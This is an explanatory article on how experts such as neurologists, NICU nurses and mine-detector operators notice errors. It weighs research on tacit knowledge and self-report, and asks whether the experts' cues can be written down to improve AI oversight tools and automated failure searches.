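# How experts recognize wrong model outputs, and whether AI oversight tools can use what they know

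## What experts notice, and why oversight tools need it

People with long experience of a job can often tell that an answer, forecast or report is wrong before they can explain why. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have studied this ability since the middle of the twentieth century, and applied researchers have developed interview methods for finding out what an experienced person noticed. This research now has a new use in overseeing AI systems, which produce far more text than specialists could read. To help with this, developers build oversight tools, software that helps people find, judge or correct bad outputs. These tools would be much more useful if specialists could pass on to them what they look for, but it is not obvious that they can.

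In 2024, Google published a research paper introducing Med-Gemini, a family of AI models for medical work. In one of the paper's examples, the system found something on a brain scan that radiologists had missed, an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", or old stroke. No part of the brain is called the "basilar ganglia". The model had combined the names of the basal ganglia, which help with movement, learning and emotion, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. To a lay reader, the phrase looks like any other medical term. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the neurologist Bryan Moore caught the error after the paper's more than 50 authors and the medical professionals who reviewed it before publication had missed it. Google called the phrase a misspelling that didn't change the meaning of the report. Other doctors thought the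 error was dangerous, because strokes in these two places typically call for very different treatment.

Researchers use the word "cue" for a feature of a situation or an output that an expert uses, knowingly or not, to judge it. Moore's cue is one of the easiest to detect, because the structure does not exist and a program could have checked for it in a list of anatomical terms. Much of what experts notice is harder to define.

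### From a suspicion to a better check

For an expert's knowledge to improve an oversight tool, four things have to happen in turn:

1. An expert notices that an output is wrong.
2. Someone elicits the cue, by interviewing the expert, watching the expert work or analyzing the expert's decisions.
3. Someone writes the cue down in a form that another person or a program can use.
4. A trainee or a machine that receives the cue finds more errors than before. This improvement is called transfer.

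Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly interviews, for describing the cues, judgments and strategies behind skilled work. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides it into eliciting the knowledge, analyzing it and representing it so that others can use it. In the critical decision method, for example, an interviewer takes an expert through one difficult incident several times.

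Any of these steps can fail. Experts stop checking a system that is usually right, and then they miss its errors. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, gave The Verge an example. A doctor types "ASA 325 mg qd" and the software expands it into a plain instruction to take an aspirin every day. After enough correct expansions the doctor stops reading them, so if the software interprets "ASA" as an anesthesia standard, the doctor will miss the mistake. Elicitation fails when the expert cannot name the cue or names the wrong one. The written rule can also be too narrow or too broad. "Flag the words *basilar ganglia*" is easy to apply but catches only one error, while "flag anatomy that sounds off" covers many errors but gives a program nothing to check.

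Transfer can fail even when the written account is true and clear. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that already worked in American laboratories. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes Collins's finding that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had been in personal contact with someone who knew how. But transfer can work, as Militello (2026) reports in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. Her team built training in recognizing sepsis from interviews about real incidents at a children's hospital, and she reports that it improved both recognition and patient outcomes. This is a developer's summary of her own program, but it describes all four steps working.

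### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The laser builders lacked what is usually called tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance even if she has no idea how she does it, or a mistaken one.

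Polanyi's explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. We are aware of a face *focally* when we attend to it as a whole, and of the set of the eyes or the line of the chin *subsidiarily* when we rely on them to see the face. We can't be aware of a feature in both ways at once, because a person who attends to the chin is no longer using it to recognize anyone. He thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance.

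Polanyi accepted that research can identify the hidden particulars, so his argument does not rule out elicitation. He cited experiments in which people received an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables and learned to anticipate it, but could not say which syllables came before it. Once someone pointed the syllables out, they were easy to observe. He also held that studying the parts of a skill separately deepens understanding, provided the learner then puts them back together. But he had two reservations. A clue looks different once it is isolated and no longer working as a clue, and any instruction leaves a gap that learners have to bridge by their own effort. That gap is a problem for anyone hoping to write instructions for a machine.

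Collins later complained that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needed to be. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three things that the term had covered.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, either because they are keeping it secret or because they don't realize what the other person needs to hear. A good interviewer can get at it by asking.

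*Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. A written account of it may exist but be useless to a person. Polanyi wrote that to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Nobody can ride by that formula, but Collins pointed out that a robot with faster reactions might. The same written cue could therefore fail with a trainee and succeed with a machine. Thornton objects that we would learn about the task from the robot's success, but nothing about what the cyclist knows. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but a builder of oversight tools mostly cares about the task.

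*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language, and individuals acquire it by living in the group. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee", a phrase he chose to leave room for a future science of social life. Turner disputes that the category exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another, which Collins mistakes for a fact about a collective. If Turner is right, the barrier to writing such knowledge down may be the labor and access required.

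Experts can mix these kinds when they reject something, as a case from physics shows. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them praised the text, equations and figures, and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still declined to follow it up. Collins and Thorne (2026) list the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of accomplishment, the journal's authors and citations formed a closed circle, something was off in the style, and the paper was a typical attack on relativity, an outdated genre.

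Some of these could already go into a checklist. A program can look up an author's record, for example. A closed circle of citations is harder to check for. One could compute an index of self-citation, but Collins and Thorne do not know where the cutoff should lie, and wonder whether their own paper would fail the test. To recognize that a line of attack is out of date, one has to know what the field is currently arguing about, and physicists settle much of that in conversation. Language models learn from writing, so Collins and Thorne conclude that the models' grasp of a science is insecure while its questions are still under discussion. Their argument is more about the models' lack of access to these conversations than about their ability to reason. Elicitation is one way to supply the missing knowledge, because it turns talk into text, but someone would have to keep doing it as the field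 changed.

### Whether experts can report their own cues

Collins got most of his list by asking, which assumes that the physicists knew why they had turned the paper down. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to doubt that people generally know why they make the judgments they do. In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the related pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known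 brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a judgment are mostly consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause it. People who had only read a description of an experiment named much the same causes as those who had taken part. On this view, people's reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. This is a problem for eliciting expert knowledge, because a doctor who cites a textbook sign to justify a suspicion may be repeating the textbook rather than reporting what prompted the suspicion. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately.

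Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a person's report depends on what the researcher asks, and when. In their model, a person can report whatever is in short-term memory, roughly what he is attending to at that moment. Thinking aloud during a task therefore gives reliable data, and a specific question immediately afterwards usually does too. Answers are less reliable when the researcher asks about something the person never attended to, such as why he behaved differently from people in another group, what he would have done in other circumstances, or how he generally goes about such tasks, because he then has to infer the answer. They describe a boy who could predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune, but said he did not know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him,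 he gave a description that was wrong.

Their defense contains an exception that matters for experts. The intermediate steps of immediate recognition do not enter short-term memory, and practice makes other steps automatic, so people report neither well. A specialist's quick sense that something is wrong probably involves both. Thinking aloud should therefore show how a puzzled expert works through a hard case, but not how an expert sees a fault at a glance.

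Newer evidence is more favorable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between rental homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, then said how heavily they had weighed each attribute. Their stated weights correlated with the weights that best explained their choices, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 for movies. Observers who saw only the choices estimated the weights less accurately, which suggests that participants were not just inferring the weights from their own choices. But the participants were laypeople expressing preferences, and the researchers gave them the list of attributes, whereas an expert explaining a suspicion first has to work out which attribute prompted it.

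A cue elicited from an expert is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on someone else. A successful test shows that the cue works, but not that the expert relied on it, because even an invented reason can help a trainee if it happens to correlate with real errors.

### Where a cue can enter an automated search

Automated failure search means using software, often a language model, to generate or scan many outputs of an AI system in search of faults. A typical search runs like this:

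1. A developer describes the kind of failure to look for.
2. The software writes test prompts, or picks them from records of real use.
3. The system under test answers them.
4. A second model grades each answer against written criteria.
5. The software collects the answers with low grades and writes new prompts similar to those that produced them.
6. A person reviews some of the results.

An AI auditor is a language model instructed to examine another model's outputs or behavior and report faults. Shah hopes for something similar in hospitals, where one model would check another's text and hide or flag the doubtful parts before a doctor sees them. Jonathan Chen, a physician at Stanford, warned in the same article that AI checking AI is still imperfect.

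An expert's cue can enter this process in three places. It can shape the test prompts. For example, a neurologist who knows that people confuse the basal ganglia with the basilar artery would have the software request many reports on scans with damage in those areas. The cue can also go into the grading criteria, or rubric, which might require every anatomical term to refer to one real structure. Or the expert can leave the cue unstated and give the grading model pairs of faulty and corrected reports to learn from.

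Unlike rules, examples can pass on a useful feature that nobody knows is important. The early laser builders did not necessarily know that the inductance of the laser's top lead mattered, and Thornton doubts that any of them knew this, even tacitly. But they copied working designs that had short top leads, and the copies worked. The drawback of examples is that a model may pick up something irrelevant from them, such as their length, and there is no written rule to inspect.

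### Hits and false alarms

To find out whether a cue has helped, one needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a person or tool flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the person or tool wrongly flags. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 AI-written scan reports, of which 50 contain an error and 950 are sound, and tries two different cues on the same tool:

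| | Faulty reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 60% | 10% |
| Cue A | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 80% | 10% |
| Cue B | 40 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 80% | 40% |

Both cues help the tool find ten more errors. Cue A makes the tool better at telling faulty reports from sound ones, while cue B makes it flag far more reports of both kinds. To find 40 errors, a doctor would have to open 135 reports with cue A and 420 with cue B. A tool that flagged all 1,000 reports would have a hit rate of 100%, so a rise in the hit rate alone is not evidence of transfer.

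## Neonatal nurses interviewed about babies they suspected were ill

A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit (NICU) looks after one or two sick or premature babies through a twelve-hour shift, so she is often the first to notice when one gets worse. Researchers have interviewed these nurses to record what they noticed in babies they suspected were ill. Two of the studies, from the 1990s, used the critical decision method. A children's hospital later designed prediction software around interviews with its own NICU staff.

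### How the critical decision method works

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. They found that experienced commanders rarely described choosing between options. A commander recognized a fire as a familiar kind, and so knew what he could achieve, what to watch, what would probably happen next and what to do first. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It happens quickly and is only partly conscious, so commanders find it hard to explain their decisions.

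The interview therefore covers one real event. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, look for a difficult incident, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. Routine cases are less useful because most trained people can handle them. Incidents that the expert got wrong are also useful. The interview takes place afterwards because researchers can't schedule emergencies and few people are willing to think aloud during one.

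Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, lists questions that can bring suitable cases to mind. One is about a time when the expert "recognized that something was amiss". Another is about a time when the expert noticed things that other people did not, with the follow-up "Were you right?"

Once they have settled on an incident, the interviewer and the expert go over it several times:

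1. The expert tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens.
2. They build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point. Going back over the events this way can revive details that the expert left out of the first telling.
3. The interviewer looks for shifts, meaning points where the expert began to see the situation differently. For each one, the interviewer asks what prompted it and what the expert then expected to happen.
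4. The interviewer asks about decisions. What else could the expert have done, and why didn't she? What mistakes would a less experienced person have made?
5. The interviewer changes the facts and asks "what if" questions.

The order and the choice of questions, or probes, vary between projects. Klein and MacGregor's examples from their studies of firefighters show what the main probes bring out:

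| Probe | Example |
|---|---|
| Cues | The color of the smoke showed how hot the fire was. |
| Causes | The way a roof was built determined whether firefighters could go onto it. |
| Changes of goal | The fire was too advanced to put out, so the residents had to leave at once. |
| Alternatives | The rescuers could have used a harness, a strap or a ladder belt. |
| Similar cases | A commander remembered a billboard that fell when its supports burned, and moved the crowd back. |
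| "What if" questions | An officer explained what might have happened if he had not acted. |

"What if" questions are useful because people often leave their expectations out of a story. A fire officer who explains what would have happened without his order also reveals how he expected the fire to develop.

### An example

This incident is invented, but the signs in it are real signs of necrotizing enterocolitis (NEC), a disease of newborns in which an infection kills part of the bowel. A nurse is looking after a premature baby who gets milk through a tube. Before each feed, she draws out the aspirate, which is whatever is left in the baby's stomach.

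| Time | What the nurse noticed | What she thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | More milk than usual left in the stomach | Slow digestion, common at this age |
| 11 p.m. | Belly slightly larger than at the start of the shift | Probably still slow digestion, but worth watching |
| 2 a.m. | Baby paler and less active, with two pauses in breathing | Possibly NEC, so she calls the doctor |

The interviewer would spend most of the time on the change at 2 a.m. At first the nurse might say only that the baby didn't look right. When the interviewer asks what she saw, she remembers the baby's color and how little the baby moved during a diaper change. The interviewer then asks what she had expected at 11 p.m., and she says that if the cause was slow digestion, the belly should have gone down by the next feed.

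The interviewer then asks what she would have done if the belly had grown but the baby had stayed pink and active. She says she would have measured the belly again after the next feed. Her answer shows that she acted on the combination of signs, which a list of them would not have shown. When asked what a new nurse might have done, she says that a new nurse might have found a harmless explanation for each sign and never put them together.

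### What the nurses described

In the earlier of the two studies, published in 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found that NICU nurses gave more information when interviewed with the critical decision method than in other interviews. They used the nurses' accounts to produce a guide to recognizing early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some of the cues in the guide were absent from the medical literature. This suggests that some of the nurses' tacit knowledge was of Collins's relational kind, which people can share when asked. But the extra information wasn't necessarily accurate, and a cue may be missing from the literature because nobody has studied it or because it doesn't work.

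The later study looked at NEC. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, cites estimates that the disease affects between 1% and 7.7% of babies admitted to NICUs and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Early detection is critical, but the early signs are ambiguous. Nearly all of them are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay, and they are easy to mistake for the effects of an immature digestive system.

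Militello's team interviewed nurses at three hospitals for an hour and a half to two hours each. Fourteen were experienced nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients, and they averaged ten years in a NICU. The other five averaged two years. The interviewers asked first for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected NEC, then for one in which the nurse had suspected it and been wrong, and for one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or blamed them on something else.

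The researchers divided each incident at the points where the nurse's assessment changed. They counted 117 changes, an average of 3.8 per incident. That implies about 31 incidents from 19 nurses, so many of the nurses cannot have described all three kinds of incident.

Two people independently coded the transcripts for 24 of the shifts, and one coder then did the rest. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the cues, 0.82 for how concerned the nurse was, 0.74 for whether she suspected NEC and only 0.50 for what she did. The agreement on cues and concern is good, but it shows only that the coders understood the nurses in the same way, not that the nurses were right about the babies.

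The nursing textbooks that Militello consulted mostly listed signs of NEC without separating early ones from late ones, and concentrated on the belly. From the interviews she built a framework with three groups of cues:

| Group | Cues | What experienced nurses do |
|---|---|---|
| Early digestive cues | Growing belly, milk left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel, vomiting | With one or two of these, begin to suspect NEC and look for more signs |
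| Infection cues | Poor circulation, change of color, change in activity, more pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats, changing need for oxygen, unstable temperature, "look of the baby" | With two or more early digestive cues as well, usually tell a doctor or charge nurse, so that feeding can stop |
| Late digestive cues | Discolored, hard or tender belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool, dramatic change in an early digestive cue | With any of these, call the doctor immediately |

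The framework adds a good deal to a plain list because nurses can use it to decide which cues to combine and what to look for next. Militello also found that experienced nurses interpret a sign in the context of the particular baby. When a reading seems out of range, they search the chart for another explanation before treating it as a warning.

Most entries are specific enough to teach, and a program could check several of them, such as belly measurements or temperature. But "look of the baby" is barely more explicit than the feeling that something is wrong. The interviews showed that nurses use it without breaking it down into features someone else could look for.

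Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggested that the less experienced nurses, who all had at least two years in nursing, may already have had enough time to learn to assess NEC. With only five nurses in that group, the study could also have missed a real difference. Or experienced nurses may be better at seeing the cues than at naming them. Two nurses can both report that a change of color worried them, even if one would have noticed a much fainter change. Interviews about different babies at different hospitals would not reveal that difference.

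### Whether the cues predict illness

The nurses already knew what had happened to the babies when they were interviewed. A nurse who knows that a baby had NEC may remember a slightly swollen belly as a warning, even if she thought little of it at the time. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that the best time to ask a specific question is immediately after the event, but the nurses were asked about events that may have been months old. Klein and MacGregor found that people's memory of critical incidents seemed good even after a year or more, and noted that people had thought about and discussed the events since. This may preserve the memory, but it could also change it, since a nurse may repeat an explanation that she and her colleagues worked out later.

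Klein and MacGregor also acknowledged that vivid events come to mind more easily than ordinary ones, which biases the incidents experts choose to describe. They found it particularly difficult to elicit cues for decisions based on recognition. Experts could name their cues more easily when they had been under less time pressure and able to deliberate. This is somewhat encouraging for the nursing studies, because NEC and sepsis often develop over hours, whereas a fire commander may have less than a minute to decide.

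Militello asked about false suspicions and missed cases, which could have helped with both hindsight and selection. If nurses describe the same cues whether or not the baby turned out to be ill, the cues are not much use for recognizing illness. But she tallied the cues by how concerned the nurse was, and did not report them separately for babies with and without the disease. Her framework is therefore evidence of what makes nurses worry. A growing belly came up in 8 of the 28 shifts at the lowest level of concern and 5 of the 26 at the highest, so it means little by itself even as a sign of concern.

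An invented example shows why it matters to study babies without the disease too. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 babies develop NEC, and that a growing belly appears in 36 of those 40 and in half of the other 960. Nurses recalling real cases of NEC would mention the sign nearly every time, but only 7% of the 516 babies with the sign would have the disease. Finding this out requires checking how often the sign appears in healthy babies, and people seldom tell stories about babies who stayed well.

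### From interviews to prediction software

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's large NICU had developed a machine-learning model to predict sepsis from patients' electronic records. Before putting such a model into use, they interviewed 31 of the unit's clinicians, including 11 nurses. *Using a Sociotechnical Model to Understand Challenges with Sepsis Recognition* describes the results. The interviews covered more than the critical decision method usually does, including teamwork and technology, but they also included questions about difficult cases.

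Every participant talked about the baby's own baseline. Most NICU babies have vital signs outside the normal range, so a fixed threshold is a poor guide. Nurses instead watch for changes from what is usual for that baby. Several participants said that experienced nurses either could explain a concern in detail or had only a "gut feeling", which colleagues generally trusted. Newer nurses ranged from worrying about any change to missing significant signs.

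Some of this is easy to write down. The hospital's guidance, *Evaluating Signs/Symptoms Concerning for Infection*, tells staff to discuss whether a sign is a change from the baby's baseline and whether it could have another cause. Experienced nurses had described much the same habit to Militello. The interviews also included cases in which someone noticed a problem but treatment still came late. Better cues would not have prevented these delays, which happened because information was held up in the chain of command or a nurse was reluctant to raise a vague concern.

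The hospital's clinicians often think about sepsis in two stages. They first identify at-risk babies, whom they call "watchers", and then look for signs that a watcher is deteriorating. In *Aligning prediction models with clinical information needs*, Cao, Masino and colleagues (2025) built a program with the same two stages and compared it with a single model that used all the information at once.

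The researchers chose 28 pieces of information that clinicians and nurses had identified as important and that the hospital's electronic records routinely contained. These included vital signs, medical equipment such as breathing machines, other illnesses, and nurses' notes of lethargy or poor circulation. To represent each baby's baseline, the researchers calculated the difference between the current reading and the baby's average over the previous 24 hours for temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure.

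The first stage used all 28 pieces of information to estimate which babies might become infected. The researchers trained it on data from 12 hours before staff suspected sepsis. The second stage used 14 of these that change quickly, mostly vital signs, to estimate which babies were already infected. The program raised an alarm only if both stages did. The researchers tested it on records from one hour before staff recognized a possible infection, since even short delays in treatment increase the risk of death. The data consisted of 1,706 observations of 1,094 babies, half of them cases of sepsis.

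The researchers tried two machine-learning techniques. The better one, XGBoost, gave these results:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 85% | 33% |
| Second stage alone | 77% | 26% |
| Both stages together | 72% | 16% |
| Single model | 77% | 17% |

The single model detected five more of every 100 infected babies than the two-stage program did, but raised about one more false alarm per 100 uninfected ones. With logistic regression, the simpler technique, the single model had a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with 65% and 18% for the two-stage program. Cao and colleagues judged the two-stage program's hit rate too low for clinical use.

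Requiring two alarms reduces hits because the program misses any infected baby that either stage misses. The researchers had hoped that the stages would at least give false alarms for different babies, so that each would cancel many of the other's. If the false alarms had been independent, only about 9% of uninfected babies would have set off both stages (33% of 26%). The actual figure was 16%, so the stages often gave false alarms for the same babies.

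Clinicians probably combine the two stages better than this. A nurse who sees that a baby has turned gray is unlikely to ignore it because the baby was not on a list of watchers, but the program would raise no alarm in that case. The researchers also set the alarm threshold for each stage separately, aiming for an 80% hit rate at the hour it was trained on, and did not adjust the combination. A more sensitive setting would have caught more infections and raised more false alarms. The result is therefore evidence against this particular imitation of the clinicians' reasoning, but it doesn't show that their reasoning is poor.

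It also doesn't show whether the cues from the interviews were useful, since both programs used them. Testing that would require a comparison with a model that lacked them. The five inputs that most influenced the single model's predictions were whether the baby had a central line (a tube into a large vein), temperature, the amount of oxygen in the air the baby was breathing, age and whether the baby was on a breathing machine. Several of these reflect how sick a baby already was, or treatments that doctors had already chosen. The subtler observations that nurses described are not among the five, which hints that they were less useful to the model, although that might be because the records captured them poorly.

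Cao and colleagues used equal numbers of infected and uninfected observations, so their study also can't show how many false alarms staff would face on a real ward, where sepsis is much rarer. Even a good prediction helps only if nurses and doctors respond to it well.

### From interviews to sepsis training

Interviews can also provide material for training. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, used critical decision interviews to write realistic scenarios in which nursing students could practice detecting sepsis in adults. They then ran a Delphi study, in which specialists work toward agreement over several rounds of questions, to choose the curriculum's content and teaching methods. This is a sensible way to decide what to teach, but agreement among specialists is not evidence that students will detect more sepsis.

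The sepsis training that Militello helped develop for pediatricians has been in use longer. According to her 2026 thesis, her team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty, and collected 23 incidents. One of the most important cues was how quickly color returns to the skin after someone presses on it, which doctors assessed in different ways. Ordinary simulations often left out such cues because they are hard to reproduce on a mannequin. The team showed trainees videos of changing skin and packed the mannequin's hands and feet in ice to make them feel cold. The team also made the simulated illness develop slowly, because several doctors had described patients whose gradual decline was easy to miss.

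The evidence that this training works is weaker than Militello's summary suggests. Before the hospital adopted the scenarios, 18 doctors each went through three sepsis simulations, and they recognized sepsis in only 19 of the 54 runs. The odds of recognizing it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have been no better. Even a clear difference between the two groups would show only that the scenarios called for expertise, not that practicing on them improved anyone's performance.

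Militello's evidence that the training helped comes from faculty members, who reported that residents had become better at recognizing sepsis, and from a series of missed cases in units whose staff had not received the training. She calls this a natural experiment but acknowledges that "we cannot know for certain". The units also differed in other ways, including which staff covered them. A more direct test would give the same unfamiliar cases to doctors with and without the training, and include enough patients without sepsis to count the false alarms.

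## Mine detectors and chick sexers whose cues were taught to beginners

Army researchers ran a more direct test of this kind with soldiers who search for landmines. A spot either has a mine under it or doesn't, so researchers can count how many mines a soldier finds before and after learning an expert's methods.

In the 1990s, American soldiers searched for mines with a handheld metal detector, the AN/PSS-12. In Army tests in 1991, they found nearly all the mines that contained a lot of metal, but only 3% of the dummy M14s, which are small plastic antipersonnel mines with very little metal. *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (Staszewski, 2002) describes a project to find out whether anyone could do better with the same detector, and whether others could learn their technique.

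### What the two experts did

James Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with two very experienced operators, the Vietnam veteran Floyd Rockwell and a protégé of Rockwell's. He first tested them on a range with many types of mine, and they did well on every type, including those with little metal. Testing people this way is a better way to choose experts than asking managers to nominate them, which was how Militello had found her nurses.

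He then filmed the two men as they searched for disarmed mines, recording the positions of the detector, its clicks and what the men said as they thought aloud. Unlike an interview about a past incident, this didn't rely on the experts' memory, and it let Staszewski see things they did without mentioning them.

Minkel reports in *Swept Up in Land Mines* that the experts' technique differed from the Army's in two main ways. Army instructions recommended moving the detector at three feet per second, but the experts moved it at about one, in overlapping sweeps. They also used the clicks to build a mental image of the object's outline, rather than just listening for them. Staszewski described this as "prospecting for familiar spatial patterns".

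The Army later taught much the same technique for a newer detector, the AN/PSS-14, which combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. Instructors call the pattern of sound around a buried object its footprint. Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training*, describe how a soldier maps one:

1. When the detector sounds, the soldier moves it around the spot to find where the sound starts and stops.
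2. He marks the edges of this area at the three, six and nine o'clock positions. Beginners use poker chips, and later they picture the edges.
3. He finds the center, where the sound of a mine should be strongest.
4. He sweeps the radar over the area inside those edges, because a mine should set it off and a nail usually won't.
5. He compares the whole pattern with those of mines he has met before.

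The two parts of the experts' technique depend on each other. With the newer detector, the sound from a metal mine can extend about 12 inches from its center, but the sound from a low-metal mine extends only an inch or two. A soldier who sweeps quickly or leaves gaps may never hear the low-metal mine. The cue is the shape of the area where the detector sounds, and soldiers can perceive it only by moving the detector in the right way, so they could not have learned it from a recording of the clicks, however carefully labeled.

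### How much the soldiers improved

Staszewski turned his account of the experts' skill into a training program, which he and Alan Davison of the Army Research Laboratory tested in 1999. They began with 20 combat engineers who had just finished the Army's standard training. On a first test with dummy mines, the engineers found 57% of all targets, 40% of the low-metal ones and 16% of the M14s.

Some of the engineers then received 12 to 15 hours of the new training each, and the rest served as a control group. On the second test, the trained group found 94% of the targets, three times the control group's rate. For M14s, its rate was more than six times as high. These ratios slightly overstate the gain, because the control group's implied rate of about 31% was much lower than the two groups' combined rate on the first test. The rise from 57% to 94% is a more cautious measure, and it is still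 very large.

The soldiers did as well when they repeated the test in body armor. Eight of them then searched for real mines with disconnected firing mechanisms, on a gravel road where it was harder to see which ground they had already covered. They found 97% of the mines, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%. So they had not just learned the quirks of the dummies, which were hockey pucks with small pieces of metal inside. In February 2002 the Army's Engineer School approved replacing its existing training with the new program.

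Shorter versions helped too. Eleven noncommissioned officers who trained for three to four hours improved in a similar pattern but by less, particularly on the mines with the least metal. Staszewski suspected that the shorter practice was mainly responsible, though heavy rain, which affects the detector, may have contributed. Two weeks later, instructors at Fort Polk in Louisiana gave other soldiers a class of 20 to 30 minutes and a few minutes of practice each. These were the results:

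| Type of mine | Found with the old technique | Found with the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| M14 (low metal) | 65 of 375 (17%) | 235 of 310 (76%) |
| PMA3 (low metal) | 106 of 300 (35%) | 215 of 248 (87%) |
| VS 2.2 (low metal) | 66 of 225 (29%) | 159 of 186 (85%) |
| M16 (high metal) | 54 of 75 (72%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
| M15 (high metal) | 56 of 75 (75%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |

These figures are weaker evidence than the 1999 experiment. There was no control group, and the soldiers went through the lanes again right after their first attempt, so some may have remembered where the mines were. The instructors who collected the figures were also enthusiastic about the new technique.

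### What caused the improvement

Unlike the control group, the trained engineers in the 1999 experiment learned the experts' sweep and the footprints, practiced for many hours with immediate feedback after each attempt, and used a camera system that showed them which patches of ground they had missed. Staszewski didn't try to separate the effects of his training aids. To find out how much the experts' knowledge contributed, he would have needed a second group that spent the same 12 to 15 hours practicing the Army's own technique with the same feedback.

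Soldiers in the Fort Polk class went from finding 33% of all the mines to finding 84%, even though the class left out much of the training. Major Mize, the officer in charge, wrote to Staszewski that there had been no time to "go into great detail on pattern recognition". The camera system never worked properly, and the instructors gave up on it after the second day. If memory of the lanes doesn't account for most of the improvement, the slow, overlapping sweep probably does. In that case, the most valuable thing the experts had to teach was also the easiest to write down. An instructor can explain in a sentence that soldiers should move the detector at a third of the usual speed, but recognizing a footprint takes practice. The longer training may still have been necessary for the hardest mines, since the soldiers at Fort Polk missed about a quarter of the M14s.

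A machine could in principle use the same instructions. Staszewski reports that Herman Herman, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had built an autonomous robot that searched with the experts' techniques and had begun testing it in the field, but Staszewski gives no results for the robot. The project is close to Collins's idea that a written account of a bodily skill might be more useful to a robot than to a person.

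All the scores from this project are hit rates. The team had tools for scoring false alarms, but Staszewski's report does not give false-alarm rates. Later research on the newer detector suggests that this omission is serious.

### Forgetting, and mistaking scrap for mines

Staszewski also helped develop training for the AN/PSS-14 based on an analysis of expert skill. In a test in Afghanistan, soldiers who hadn't used the detector for a month or more found 73.6% of the mines before refresher training and 98.6% after it.

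Hancock (2006), in *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days*, measured this forgetting in an experiment. He recruited young men from schools, colleges and National Guard units, trained them for a week, and retested them on the same lane after one, two or three months. He analyzed the results of 48 of them:

| Time without practice | Found at the end of training | Found at the retest |
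|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 94% | 88% |
| 60 days | 98% | 84% |
| 90 days | 91% | 83% |

The overall decline was clear, but the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. The true loss may be greater, because everyone had a 30-minute refresher before the retest. The men rarely failed to notice a mine. More often they marked a spot too far from its center, so they had become worse at mapping the footprint rather than at sweeping.

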